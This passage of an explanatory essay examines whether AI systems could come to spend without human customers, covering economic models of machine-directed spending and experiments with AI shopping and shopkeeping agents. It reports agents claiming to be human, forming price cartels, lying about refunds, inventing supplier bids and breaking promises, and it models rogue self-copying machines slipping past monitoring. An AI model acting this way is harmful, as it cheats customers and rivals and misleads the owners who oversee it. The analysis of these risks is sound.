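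Owners may eventually go back to buying things that people make. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI, argues in *The "AI Job Apocalypse" Is a Complete Fantasy* that the newly rich will have to spend their money somewhere and will create new service industries. Imas says in the interview with Patel that investment becomes less profitable as capital accumulates, which gives owners a reason to spend more on themselves. Both are possible, but they restore wages only if owners want human work and will pay enough for it.

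However, Patel points out that Mark Zuckerberg could turn his Meta shares into income and spend it, but prefers to have the company build data centres. Phil Trammell, an economist at the research organisation Epoch, says in the same interview that people who never tire of accumulating capital will save the most, and so will probably end up with most of the wealth. Their preferences would then determine a growing share of total spending.

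Governments could step in, and Imas expects them to if unemployment jumps. He says that a quick rise of two or three percentage points would become a national emergency, and that the response to Covid showed how fast governments can spend in one. He worries more about a slow decline. American telephone companies automated the work of their operators between about 1920 and 1940. Most of the operators found other work at lower pay, and the change never looked like a crisis.

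## Could an economy of AI systems grow without human customers?

Automatic exchanges replaced telephone operators, but the customers were still people. In 2016 the blogger Scott Alexander imagined an economy in which automation replaces the customers too. His essay *Ascended Economy?* begins with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers have families to support, its chief executive wants a yacht, and its shareholders are saving for retirement. The final customer is a mother who buys a car to take her child to soccer practice.

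Alexander then removes these people one at a time. A program designs better batteries than the inventor did, robots replace the workers, and an algorithm runs the business more profitably than the chief executive did. An automated investment fund buys the company. Its batteries now go into trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies. If the same thing happened everywhere, the result would be what he calls an ascended economy, which could open mines, build railways and grow strongly without making anything for people.

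He also raises the main objection to it. The first companies could sell only to people, and later companies sold either to people or to companies that did. However long this chain becomes, it should still end with human customers, because nobody has a reason to finance a chain that doesn't end with them. Human investors should remain the "stockholders of last resort" at the other end.

Alexander suggests three ways this might fail. Two companies could form a loop by accident, for instance if a mining company bought only mining robots and sold only steel, while a robot maker bought only steel and sold only mining robots. They could expand together whether or not anyone else wanted steel. Small errors could also build up along a long chain of companies. If a hundred companies stood between a mine and the consumer, and each devoted 99% of its effort to what the next one needed, only 0.99^100,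 or about 37%, of the mine's effort would serve the consumer. Or someone could deliberately set up a non-human spender, such as an automated charity that pays for mathematical research forever.

One of Alexander's readers, commenting as Graeme, doubted that anything could replace the consumer. Graeme argued that even if AI made almost everyone's work obsolete, a few million extremely rich owners would remain, and the economy could change only as fast as people put AI in charge of it. Alexander doesn't expect an ascended economy either, because he thinks superintelligent AI would probably transform the world before anyone could build a whole economy around it.

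### Whose money is it?

An AI agent that buys things does not necessarily replace a human customer. When an agent orders flour for a bakery, the order is intermediate demand, like a café's order for coffee beans. Agents could make every purchase between the farm and the shop, and this trade would still end if people stopped buying bread.

Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, formalizes this idea in welfare economics. Perrier calls an AI that chooses on someone's behalf a "delegate" and counts its spending as part of that person's budget. The delegate has no budget of its own, and if it chooses badly, the person bears the loss.

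Anton Korinek does the accounts differently. Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents*, divides output between the two kinds of users:

total output = what people absorb + what machines absorb

*The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, from the Darden School of Business, states that "humans consume food and machines absorb electricity." This distinction is useful for tracking where resources go, and it makes clear that people and machines can compete for them. But it doesn't show whose wants the resources serve. The electricity that runs a robot cook counts as machine absorption even when the robot is making somebody's dinner.

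*When AIs become consumers* (Rushkoff, 2025) describes the popular version of the idea, in which AI systems earn cryptocurrency by working for companies and spend it on energy, memory, network access and processing power. Technology companies could then sell to trillions of machines instead of people. But the companies that employ these machines need money to pay them. If that money comes from human customers, the machines' purchases are like the bakery's flour. If it comes only from other machines, the economy is a larger version of the steel loop, and somebody must have a reason to keep it going. In Rushkoff's story, a small elite of owners keeps it going because they live in luxury on the proceeds, so the economy still has a few human customers.

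Rushkoff sees a hopeful side to this, because people could go back to providing food and housing for each other if the machine economy stopped supplying them. He admits that the two economies would compete for energy, and presumably they would also compete for land.

Human customers could lose control of spending in two ways. The first is that owners reinvest forever. A woman whose AI systems earn $1 million a year might spend it all on more computers. She can stop whenever she likes, but if neither she nor her heirs ever do, no household gets anything from the money.

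The other is that AI systems keep and spend their own income, whether or not the law recognises them as owners. Alexander sketches a ride-hailing service with no company behind it. The software takes a small cut of each fare and offers it as a bounty to anyone who supplies the processing power it needs. This service still depends on human passengers, but a service that earned its fees from other machines would not need human customers. Trade between machines might arise without anyone designing it, since simulated agents in *AI Agent Economics* (2026) began exchanging resources without any economic instructions.

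Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, describe an economy that grows without human customers as the second stage of a possible future. In the first stage, people do little paid work but still consume most of what the economy produces. In the second, AGI systems produce most of the output and also use a growing share of it for purposes that don't serve human consumption.

### How quickly could machines outspend people?

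Suppose that people direct 99% of all spending, either themselves or through AI that works for them, and that machines direct the other 1% towards their own expansion. Human-directed spending grows by 3% a year and machine-directed spending by 30%. The two are equal when

99 × 1.03^t = 1 × 1.30^t

which gives t = ln 99 ÷ ln(1.30 ÷ 1.03), or about 20 years.

| Year | Human-directed spending | Machine-directed spending | Human share |
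|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 1 | 99% |
| 10 | 133 | 14 | 91% |
| 20 | 179 | 190 | 48% |
| 30 | 240 | 2,620 | 8% |

In this example, humans lose economic power relative to machines, but nobody has to get poorer. Human-directed spending has risen by about 79% by the time machine-directed spending catches up with it. A household with 79% more money could still end up worse off, though, if machines bid up the price of land and energy.

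The gap between the growth rates matters more than the starting point. If machines began with 0.1% of spending instead of 1%, they would catch up in about 30 years instead of 20. If machine-directed spending grew by only 10% a year, catching up from 1% would take about 70 years. Alexander is right that his mathematics charity would be only as powerful as its share of the money, which he finds reassuring, but the share would not stay small if the charity's investments kept growing faster than everyone else's.

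The example assumes 30% annual growth without explaining it. Machines would have to keep adding power stations, factories and mines at that rate for decades. At 18% a year, the rate that output growth eventually reaches in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, machines would need about 34 years to catch up.

The example also assumes that people have no claim on what the machines accumulate. In *The future of tax policy* (2026), Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing AGI capital to harvesting, where taking more now leaves less to grow. In a simple version of their problem, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at about 4% a year. If machine capital grew by 30% a year before such a tax, it would still grow by about 26% after it. People would receive a small share of an enormous stock of capital, and their payments would grow at the same rate as the stock.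 Korinek and Lockwood describe this as a longer-term option.

### What happens when machines make machines?

None of this explains how spending by machines for machines would begin in an economy where people own everything. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) offers an explanation, using the model of undetected copying that Hadfield and Koh describe.

In the model, a machine is a piece of hardware with an AI inside. It uses electricity to produce output, and the AI divides the output between new machines and goods for people. Machines wear out after one period, so the economy has to keep replacing them. People own all the firms and electricity, decide how much power each machine gets, and can unplug any machine. But they can't rewrite the software, and each AI copies itself onto every machine it makes.

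A simple production function shows what is at stake. Let H be the number of machines and E the supply of electricity, both in millions, with E fixed at 1:

output = 4 × H × E ÷ (H + E)

| Machines (H) | Output | Needed to replace machines | Left for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.67 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

People do best with one million machines. Machines beyond that still raise output, but by less than it takes to replace them, and at three million, replacing machines uses up all the output and leaves nothing for people.

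(Ely and Szentes also assume the Inada conditions, under which the first tiny amount of any input is infinitely productive per unit. This function drops that assumption, since a first sliver of hardware adds only 4 units of output per unit of hardware. For hardware, the condition conflicts with their other assumption that one machine's output has an upper limit, and the example works without it.)

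In the efficient economy, a machine, a unit of electricity and a unit of goods each cost $1. A firm spends $2 on a machine and a unit of electricity, then sells one new machine and one unit of goods for a total of $2. People earn $1 for each unit of electricity and spend it on the goods.

Now suppose a copying error creates a few rogue machines. With a full unit of power, each makes 1.5 new machines and only half a unit of goods, so its total output is still 2.

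If buyers can read the software, rogue machines can sell at a different price from other machines. If that price is zero, a firm that runs a rogue machine would pay $1 for electricity and get 50 cents' worth of goods, so it would leave the machine unplugged and the fault would die out. Ely and Szentes prove that prices like these can keep the economy efficient, but not that the market must arrive at them. If rogue machines sold for $1 like all the others, a firm would earn the usual $2 by running one and would have no reason to stop.

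**If the machines are opaque**, they must all sell at the same price. The firm with the rogue machine sells 1.5 machines and half a unit of goods for a total of $2, so it notices nothing wrong. The copies inherit the fault, and each rogue machine leaves 1.5 successors while a normal machine leaves one. If one machine in a thousand is rogue at first, more than 5% are rogue after ten generations.

In the only outcome that is stable against further errors of this kind, there are three million machines and people consume nothing. Each machine has a third of a unit of electricity, which is just enough to make one replacement, so a machine that would copy itself faster doesn't have the electricity to do so.

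People still own the firms and the electricity, but this no longer helps them. The software now turns all output into more machines, however much power each machine gets, so owners get only more machines if they supply more electricity and nothing if they cut it off. Electricity becomes worthless because nobody can use it to make anything people want. This happens even though no one has stolen anything and every firm has responded sensibly to the prices it faced.

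### Why do small errors escape detection?

Ely and Szentes find that the outcome is the same when buyers have some information about the machines as when they have none.

Before buying a machine, firms in this version see a slightly inaccurate count of how many machines its maker produced. Suppose the count can be off by up to 0.1 in either direction, and that errors become steadily rarer towards that limit. A normal machine, which makes one copy, then shows a count between 0.9 and 1.1. Anything above 1.1 exposes a rogue. To give the market its best chance, suppose buyers destroy every copy made by an exposed machine. The rogue type then grows by this factor in each generation:

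growth = copies per machine × chance of escaping exposure

| Copies per machine | Chance of exposure | Growth per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 100% | 0 |
| 1.05 | 12.5% | 0.919 |
| 1.01 | 0.5% | 1.005 |

Monitoring eliminates machines with large faults but misses one that makes 1% too many copies. Halving the excess halves the machine's copying advantage but cuts its chance of detection to a quarter. The advantage must therefore outweigh the risk of detection when the fault is small enough. If the counts are more accurate, the fault has to be smaller to survive, but it still can.

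The mathematics is correct but leaves out how long the process takes. A rogue type that grows by 0.5% per generation needs about 139 generations to double. If the count is ten times more accurate, the fastest-growing rogue gains only about 0.005% per generation and needs nearly 14,000 generations to double. Exposed machines might fare better than I have supposed, in which case rogues would spread faster, but for machines that last a year, good monitoring could still delay the problem for longer than recorded history.

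The result also depends on errors in the count becoming gradually less likely as they get larger. If every error up to 0.1 were equally likely, a machine with 1% too many copies would be exposed 5% of the time, and its type would shrink. The model also assumes that buyers accept any count a normal machine could show as proof that the machine is normal. A real buyer would become suspicious if a supplier's machines scored 1.09 year after year.

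### Could owners find and repair the faulty machines?

Current hardware does not reproduce in this way. A new chip does not carry a copy of the software that ran the factory, and its buyer decides what to install. Ely and Szentes also have in mind a looser kind of reproduction, in which AI systems help train new ones. That already happens, and a fault could pass from one system to its successor. But developers test the successor and can refuse to release it or withdraw it afterwards, as OpenAI did with its flattering version of ChatGPT.

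Even occasional repairs would make a large difference in the model. Suppose owners reinstalled the original software on a random 1% of machines in each generation, without knowing which were faulty. The rogue type that grew by a factor of 1.005 would now change by a factor of 1.005 × 0.99, or about 0.995, and would slowly disappear. Rogues that made 1.5 copies in an opaque market would be much harder to eliminate, since owners would have to reset more than a third of all machines every generation. In both cases, owners would need a trusted, clean copy of the software.

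Owners could also inspect the machines. In the example, a firm could run a sample of them for a day and count the goods they make. It could do this even in the final state, where people consume nothing. Electricity is free by then, so a firm that found one machine with the original software could give it a full unit of power and sell the goods it made. The model excludes this because its firms treat all machines alike. Long before the final state, people would notice the shops emptying and have good reason to investigate.

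Ely and Szentes don't show how the economy would get to that point either. They show that a small number of rogues can upset the efficient economy but not the one without consumption. Their result is therefore a poor forecast, but it is a serious objection to the idea that ownership and competitive prices are enough to protect human welfare, because people in the model have both. Buyers can only select against a fault they can see, and here the firm that causes the harm doesn't lose any money.

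The problem would be more realistic if AI systems wrote most of their successors' software and people could no longer check it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes how such an economy might end. AI agents meet the targets that firms measure but take shortcuts that nobody checks, while a growing share of resources goes to expanding the agents instead of to human consumption. Hidden faults accumulate until many connected systems fail at once. This "Hollow Economy" might look rich until shortly before it collapses. The scenario is as speculative as Alexander's, but it points to a weakness in his, because the machines would have to keep working for their economy to keep growing.

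### Would powerful AI buy anything from people?

Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless*, study AI systems that have their own money. In their model a fixed amount of money circulates among people and AI systems. Each of them always spends the same fractions of its money on its own products and on everyone else's, and chooses these fractions to get the greatest long-run benefit. With two traders, the long-run division of money is

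your share of the money = fraction they spend on you ÷ (fraction you spend on them + fraction they spend on you)

Suppose you get 1 unit of benefit for each dollar you spend on your own products and 1.5 units for each dollar you spend on your neighbour's. She spends all her money on yours. If you also spend all your money on hers, you each end up with half the money, so with $1 in circulation your benefit is 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75. If you stop buying from her, the whole dollar eventually ends up with you and your benefit is 1. Buying from her is worthwhile only if her products give you at least twice the benefit per dollar that your own do. She faces the same choice, and Cai and colleagues find that the two of you trade only if both can at least double your benefit per dollar.

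They then consider two people and two far more capable AI systems. Every buyer gets more for a dollar from either AI than from either person. The AI systems therefore never buy from people, and the money people spend on AI never returns to them. If they kept buying from AI, people would eventually run out of money, so their best choice is to trade only with each other. The result is two separate economies, and people get no benefit from superintelligence.

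This conclusion depends heavily on assuming that people earn money only by selling things. A person who owned shares in the AI, or received a public benefit funded by taxing it, would get some of the money back and could keep buying. The model also assumes that prices can't adjust. In a real market, people whose work gave poor value could charge less until an AI wanted to buy it, as the human cook did when machine-made meals became cheap, although the resulting wage might be tiny. Only the long run counts in the model, so people would refuse a cure for cancer if paying for it slowly drained their savings.

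Cai and colleagues leave several of these matters to future work, including a growing money supply and the timing of benefits. They also leave ownership aside, except for one case in which a single owner controls two agents. Separate human and AI economies would not in themselves be a disaster, since people could trade with each other as they did before AI. But the model doesn't include land or energy, so it can't show whether the AI economy would leave people enough of either.

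### What if the AI spends for its owners?

All these scenarios are unlikely if AI systems do what their owners want. The systems would be spending their owners' money, so an owner who wanted a mansion would get one. Human consumption would disappear only if every owner wanted nothing but more machines, which is hard to believe of several million people, or even several hundred.

This reply is persuasive against a completely ascended economy, but it offers little reassurance for people who own nothing. It also depends on AI being obedient in small matters as well as large ones. In Ely and Szentes's model, owners lose everything because of faults too small for them to notice.

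An AI's obedience is also less reassuring when its owner gives few instructions. Someone saving for a pension rarely knows what the companies in her fund are doing, and her only instruction may be to make the fund grow. An AI manager that puts every dollar back into data centres is following that instruction. She will eventually retire and spend some of the money on groceries. But foundations and companies don't retire, so if more of the world's wealth belonged to institutions with orders to grow, it might never be spent on anything people use.

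If AI systems did spend for themselves, it might matter whether anything could be good or bad for them. Standard welfare economics counts only people. Perrier allows an AI one of four statuses: tool, delegate, "agent" or "welfare subject". Tools and delegates don't count. An agent counts because it directs its own economic life, and a welfare subject counts for a reason such as being conscious. Whether an outcome is efficient then depends on who counts.

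In the machine example, having three million machines and no goods for people is very wasteful if only people matter morally, because one million machines could have supplied everyone. If the machines also mattered and benefited from existing, the same outcome might be efficient, since feeding people would require having fewer machines. Perrier doesn't claim that any current AI is conscious or has welfare, and notes that a system can be economically powerful without mattering morally. A program's buying electricity all day isn't evidence that it enjoys anything. Even if the machines were flourishing, the market would have stopped serving human welfare, though we might regret that less.

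### Do data centres show that this has begun?

Six large AI firms committed about $300 billion to investment in 2025, according to *Liberty Street Economics*. That is about 0.9% of America's current annual GDP, and three times as much would still be less than 3%. The firms also buy imported equipment and build abroad, so not all of their spending adds to demand for American output.

Consumer spending's share of GDP barely changed in the year to the third quarter of 2026, though it should be falling if spending on machines were crowding out households. The only sign of a shift away from consumers is that laptop parts have become more expensive.

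A data centre doesn't have to be part of such a shift either. It counts as final demand, as does the café's espresso machine, but both owners expect revenue from customers to cover the cost. OpenAI uses its data centres to answer subscribers' questions, and if too few people subscribed, investors would eventually stop paying for new ones. Customers could not stop the loop of steel and mining robots by leaving.

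A real change would be slow to appear in these figures. In the growth example, machine-directed spending is still only about 3% of the total after five years. The national accounts also record each purchase under the household, business or government that makes it, so an AI fund that reinvested its income forever would look like any other company. Company accounts might give an earlier warning, since they could show whether AI firms were earning more of their revenue from one another and less from businesses that sell to households, and whether their owners ever took money out to spend.

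## Whose interests do AI agents serve when they buy and sell today?

Company accounts combine millions of purchases, but in experiments with AI agents, researchers can follow a single purchase from the person who wanted something to the money that paid for it.

### Two ways a shopping agent can go wrong

People can't tell an agent everything they want. Someone who asks an agent to buy the week's groceries may mention a budget and a nut allergy, but not that they no longer like the bread they bought last month. The agent has to guess, and Hadfield and Koh point out that if it guesses wrong, the person may get a worse basket than the same money could have bought, just as if they had chosen badly themselves. They also point out that if many agents make the same mistake, prices change for everyone, including people who do their own shopping.

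Suppose 1,000 households each buy a loaf a week. Half prefer white bread and half prefer brown, and AI agents choose the wrong loaf for 100 of them. If 50 households that wanted white get brown and 50 that wanted brown get white, the bakery still sells 500 of each. Its prices and baking plans are still right, though 100 households get the wrong bread. But if all 100 mistakes favour white, perhaps because the shopping site lists it first, the bakery sells 600 white loaves and 400 brown. It will probably bake less brown bread, and a customer who shops for herself may find that the brown has sold out.

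Hadfield and Koh say this second kind of damage is ruled out if each buyer is too small to move the price and the agents' mistakes are independent and average out to zero. The mistakes are unlikely to be independent if millions of people rely on a few models, since copies of one model will tend to make the same mistakes.

In 2025, Microsoft researchers tested leading models in Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market in which AI assistants shop for customers and other agents represent businesses. The models came close to the best possible result for customers only when the search tool worked ideally, and they did much worse as the market grew. All of them strongly favoured the first offer they received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as a better offer. If agents in real markets did the same, businesses would have good reason to spend money on answering quickly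 instead of on their products.

Agents could also lower prices, because they can compare far more shops than a person has time for, which makes sellers compete harder. Hadfield and Koh cite a model by Dai and Koh in which the agents' mistakes also push prices down, sometimes by enough to leave consumers better off overall. Hadfield and Koh are less hopeful about choices that depend on many personal details, such as finding a partner. In a model by Annie Liang, a person's AI "clone" searches an unlimited number of other people's clones for a match. If enough traits matter, small errors in the clones add up, and the person would do better to meet just two people face to face.

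### A market with agents on both sides

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week in December 2025 when agents did all the bargaining in a small market for real goods. Sixty-nine employees in the company's San Francisco office each received a $100 budget. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each employee's agent then posted offers and haggled on the office messaging system without consulting the employee again. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met afterwards to exchange the goods. On average, they rated the deals as fair, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

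The agents sometimes guessed their owners' tastes accurately but still spent the owners' money poorly. For example, one bought a man the same model of snowboard he already owned.

Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market at the same time, but nobody carried out the deals made in them. In two of these versions, each person had an even chance of getting a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Opus 4.5, the company's best at the time. Anthropic compared items that sold more than once and estimates that Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less. The average price was about $20, so the weaker agent cost its owner roughly an eighth of the price. Opus sold one broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference.

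People hardly noticed which agent they had. They rated Haiku's deals as fair as Opus's, and of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred the results from Opus and 11 those from Haiku, a split that could easily be chance. This weakens the argument that customers will abandon AI that serves them badly. If better agents also cost more, richer people could win slightly better terms in thousands of small deals without the other side knowing.

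The participants were volunteers from one company, trading with colleagues in a friendly market. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that its more expensive model gets better results. But Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, cite separate experiments in which more capable assistants negotiated better deals for their users. They expect people to respond by using their agents to negotiate more and more often, as financial firms did with high-speed trading. This could widen the gap between people with good agents and those without.

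### The shopkeeper who wanted to be nice

An agent that runs a shop has to satisfy both its owner and its customers. In Project Vend, which began in 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety company, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's office. Anthropic describes the shop as a fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The agent had to manage the stock, set prices and avoid bankruptcy. It lost money, and at one point it claimed to be human. Staff also talked it into selling tungsten cubes well below cost.

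Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that its second phase was more successful. Claudius ran on newer models, could always see what it had paid for its stock, and had to research a product before quoting a price and delivery time. Its prices rose and its delivery estimates got longer, but both were more realistic. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and Claudius opened branches in New York and London.

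Giving Claudius an AI manager helped much less. The manager, Seymour Cash, cut discounts by about 80%, but it tripled refunds and approved about eight times as many requests for leniency as it refused. Anthropic notes that both agents used the same underlying model and so shared many blind spots.

Claudius and its manager remained easy to mislead. They were ready to sign a contract setting the price of onions for the following January until an employee told them that a 1958 US law forbids it. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius offered an employee a job as a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Anthropic suspects that the agents' training to be helpful led them to do business like "a friend who just wants to be nice". Customers got bargains at the owner's expense, though many were deliberately testing how much they could get away with.

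By August 2025, Andon Labs had placed seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, with more than $14,000 in sales, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the project grew into AI-run stores and cafes within a year.

### What agents do when only profit counts

In Andon Labs' simulations, agents have often made the opposite mistake, serving the owner at the expense of everyone else. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine for a year, setting prices, ordering stock and dealing with problems such as suppliers who try to exploit it. Andon Labs tells the agent to do whatever it takes to maximize its final balance, which is averaged over five runs to give the score. In a version called Arena, several agents run competing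 machines at the same location.

Running a simulated vending machine business, Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into just over $8,000 on average, Futurism reports, compared with just under $5,500 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. In Arena, a version of the test where models compete, it organised a price cartel and steered its rivals towards expensive suppliers. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, Opus 4.6 and two later models also lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices.

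Opus 4.8 behaved better: it continued only one of these practices, price-fixing, and did less of it. But it also made less money. This may be evidence that honesty reduces profit, although Andon Labs found another possible cause. At its highest setting, Opus 4.8 wrote about five times as much reasoning as its predecessor and had to condense its memory more than twice as often, so it may have lost track of its business. And in Arena, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 earned more than Opus 4.7 while refunding every customer with a faulty item, though it took part in price cartels.

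The improvement did not last. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 invented a cheaper competing offer to push down a supplier's price, and planned to control a rival's prices by making the rival depend on it for stock. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

Claude Opus 5 then set a record, with an average final balance of $11,182. It competed against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, and the agents could email each other under pseudonyms. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Opus 5 made up supplier bids, broke agreements with its rivals and ignored complaints from customers who were owed refunds.

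A real shop could not have got away with all of this for long. Customers who don't get a refund can dispute the card payment, and a cartel can bring large fines. A shop owner would also give an agent more careful instructions. But some owners would welcome the extra profit without asking how the agent made it, and the customers who never got their refunds had no say in which agent ran the machine. The results also varied widely between models, so a business that had carefully tested one agent would know little about the one that replaced it a few months later.

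### Can software keep prices high without an agreement?

The agents in Vending-Bench formed cartels by sending each other messages, which an investigator could read. Pricing software can reach much the same result without sending messages.

Two drinks machines in a station might compete for the same 100 customers a day. Each drink costs the machine's owner $1, and customers buy from whichever machine is cheaper, or split evenly if the prices match. At $2 a drink, each owner makes $50 a day. If one owner cuts the price to $1.80, that owner gets all the customers and makes $80. But if the other responds the next day with a price war that brings both prices down to $1.20, each makes only $10 a day. Compared with staying at $2, the price cut gains $30 once and then loses $40 a day for as long as the price war lasts. Software that tries different prices and remembers the results could learn to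 stay at $2 without any instruction to cooperate.

Hadfield and Koh cite experiments by Calvano and colleagues (2020) in which independent pricing algorithms, competing repeatedly, learned to keep prices above the competitive level. Fish and colleagues (2024) found the same with language models. The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, which began using pricing software widely in 2017. Assad and colleagues (2024) found that profit margins rose at stations that adopted it, but only if they had competitors nearby. In local markets with two stations, margins rose only when both had adopted the software. This pattern suggests that the software weakened competition, because better demand prediction alone should also have raised margins at stations with no competitors. However, the researchers had to infer which stations used the software from sudden changes in how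 those stations set prices.

Hadfield and Koh describe work by Abada and Lambin suggesting that some algorithms set high prices because they don't experiment enough, rather than because they have learned a strategy of punishment. An algorithm that cuts its price during a slow week might conclude that price cuts don't work and never try one again. When Abada and Lambin forced the algorithms to keep experimenting, prices moved back towards the competitive level.

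This distinction affects what regulators can do. Competition law mostly prohibits agreements between firms, and here there may be no agreement. A rule requiring pricing software to keep testing lower prices would address poor learning, but would probably do less against software that had learned to punish a rival's price cuts. In either case, the drivers still buy petrol and pay more than they would in a competitive market.

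### What happens when agents trade only with each other?

*AI Agent Economics*, from August 2026, describes the experiment that comes closest to an economy of machines. The researchers built 24 small worlds of six agents each, which ran for up to 25 days, and didn't tell the agents how to trade. Each agent started with 38 units of energy, used 3 a day to keep running and a little more each time it used its language model, and dropped out when it ran out. Every day the researchers offered three computer security puzzles, worth 14, 22 and 34 units. The agents could send messages, hold elections and give each other energy.

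In the 12 worlds of the main experiment, the agents earned 944 units by solving puzzles and passed about 135 units to one another. Of the 34 transfers to agents that could not pay the next day's charge, 32 were enough to cover it and keep the agent going. Some transfers were loans, which the borrowers repaid.

In half of these worlds, the agents elected a leader who decided who could work on which puzzle. In the other half, the election had no effect, and the system assigned puzzles at random. Leaders with real power gave themselves more of the work, and energy became less equally distributed, but there were fewer days when nobody got a puzzle. One candidate promised another agent a puzzle in return for its support. After winning, it gave all three puzzles to others, and it later admitted breaking its promise.

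These agents developed lending and political bargaining without being asked to, although language models are trained on a great deal of text about both. But all new energy came from the researchers, who created it only when an agent solved a puzzle, so the researchers were in effect the only buyer of everything the agents made. In the one world the researchers ran without puzzles, the agents sent 76 public messages and made no transfers. One world isn't much evidence, but the result fits the view that trade between agents depends on an outside buyer.

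In four other worlds, the researchers made energy worthless, so that running out no longer stopped an agent from doing anything. The agents gave energy away only once, compared with 41 times in the matching worlds where it mattered. Yet they still competed for puzzles in 89 contested elections, and some traded votes for access to them, even though the reward for solving them was now worthless. If a company's commercial agents behaved like this, they might keep competing for tasks long after the tasks had stopped being useful, and the company would have to notice and stop them.

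### Should agents have markets of their own?

Tomašev and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, think a large economy of AI agents is coming and ask how people could keep control of it. They classify agent economies by whether people planned them and by how far events inside can affect the human economy and the other way round, which they call permeability. The experiments in this section fill three of the four combinations only if ordinary trade by agents counts as the third:

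| | Mostly sealed off | Open to the human economy |
|---|---|---|
| Planned | Vending-Bench, where agents trade with simulated money | Project Deal, where people exchanged real goods |
| Spontaneous | Agents that trade among themselves because dealing with people is impractical | Agents that buy and sell in ordinary markets |

Tomašev and colleagues expect a spontaneous and open economy of AI agents to emerge unless people choose otherwise. They worry most about speed. In the flash crash of 2010, which they attribute to automated trading, share prices collapsed faster than people could react. A similar collapse among shopping and negotiating agents could spread to ordinary businesses, so they want safeguards in place before it happens.

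Tomašev and colleagues propose giving agents their own currency. Suppose two agents want the same hotel room for their owners, and one owner cares much more about being near the beach. The agent whose owner cares less could give up the room in return for some of this currency, and later spend it on something its owner wants more. People could limit how freely agents exchange the currency for dollars, which would slow the spread of a crash. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest auctions to divide scarce resources fairly, "mission economies" that reward agents for working on shared goals, and credentials that let agents prove who they are and what they have done.

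The fairness of such an auction would depend on who gets the currency. If people can buy it with dollars, agents with rich owners will outbid the rest, as the buyer of yachts outspent the buyer of food. If each person's agent receives the same amount and can't buy more, everyone's wants count more equally. The credentials could let a supplier ask for proof of the competing offer that an agent like Fable 5 claims to have, but none of these measures would have stopped an agent from buying a second snowboard.

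The proposals are also hard to introduce one company at a time. An agent that can spend only a special currency is less useful than one that can shop anywhere, so a company that accepted the restriction alone would lose customers to its rivals. Tomašev and colleagues recognise this as a collective action problem. They also accept that a completely sealed market would be useless, because agents are meant to get things done outside it.

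### Who holds the money?

People supplied the money in both of Anthropic's experiments. Participants in Project Deal received their $100 as a gift card, adjusted for what they had bought and sold. In the second phase of Project Vend, Anthropic gave Claudius no way to pay suppliers, so that a human would check every purchase. Andon Labs handled ordering and restocking for its other machines for a fee. The sums were small and don't indicate how much agents spend in the economy as a whole.

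Most plans for larger markets still have agents act for people. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, has the user sign a digital mandate for what an agent may buy. In *Agentic Web*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025) expect agents to do most of the searching, comparing and booking online, but describe people as the "end users" and agents as go-betweens. For example, someone asks for a flight to New York within a budget, and the agent finds and books one.

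In *The Agent Economy* (2026), Minghui Xu, a computer scientist at Shandong University, observes that current agents rely on a human who holds the legal identity, the bank account or the cryptographic keys. To remove this dependence, he proposes that agents hold their own digital wallets, build their own reputations and borrow against those reputations. They would make agreements through smart contracts, programs that hold a payment and release it once certain conditions are met. An agent could then earn cryptocurrency and spend it on computing power and electricity without any person handling the money.

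Xu's case for agents without owners is partly practical. An agent might want to pay a tenth of a cent for one answer from another model, but a card company's minimum fee is about 30 cents, or 300 times as much. This is an argument for better payment systems rather than ownerless agents, because agents could make these payments cheaply while still spending their owners' money.

Xu also argues that people could not supervise millions of agents by hand. Tomašev and colleagues make much the same observation and conclude that people must set limits in advance. Their conclusion is safer, because Xu's substitute for supervision works only for things a program can check. A smart contract can confirm that a file has arrived or a calculation is correct, but not that a lease is fair to the tenant or that a shop's customers got their refunds. Xu concedes that nobody can shame, jail or meaningfully fine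 an agent, which makes it important to be able to hold an owner responsible.

So far, the evidence suggests that agents handle human demand badly, not that their trade has become independent of it. Claudius depended on staff buying snacks, and pricing software can profit only if drivers buy petrol. To trade independently of human demand, agents would have to keep their earnings and get most of their income from fees paid by other agents, which none of these experiments allowed outside a simulation. The closest an AI came to buying something for itself was in Project Deal, where an agent paid $3 for 19 ping-pong balls after its owner told it to buy itself a present for less than $5.

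## What happened to groups that lost their place in markets?

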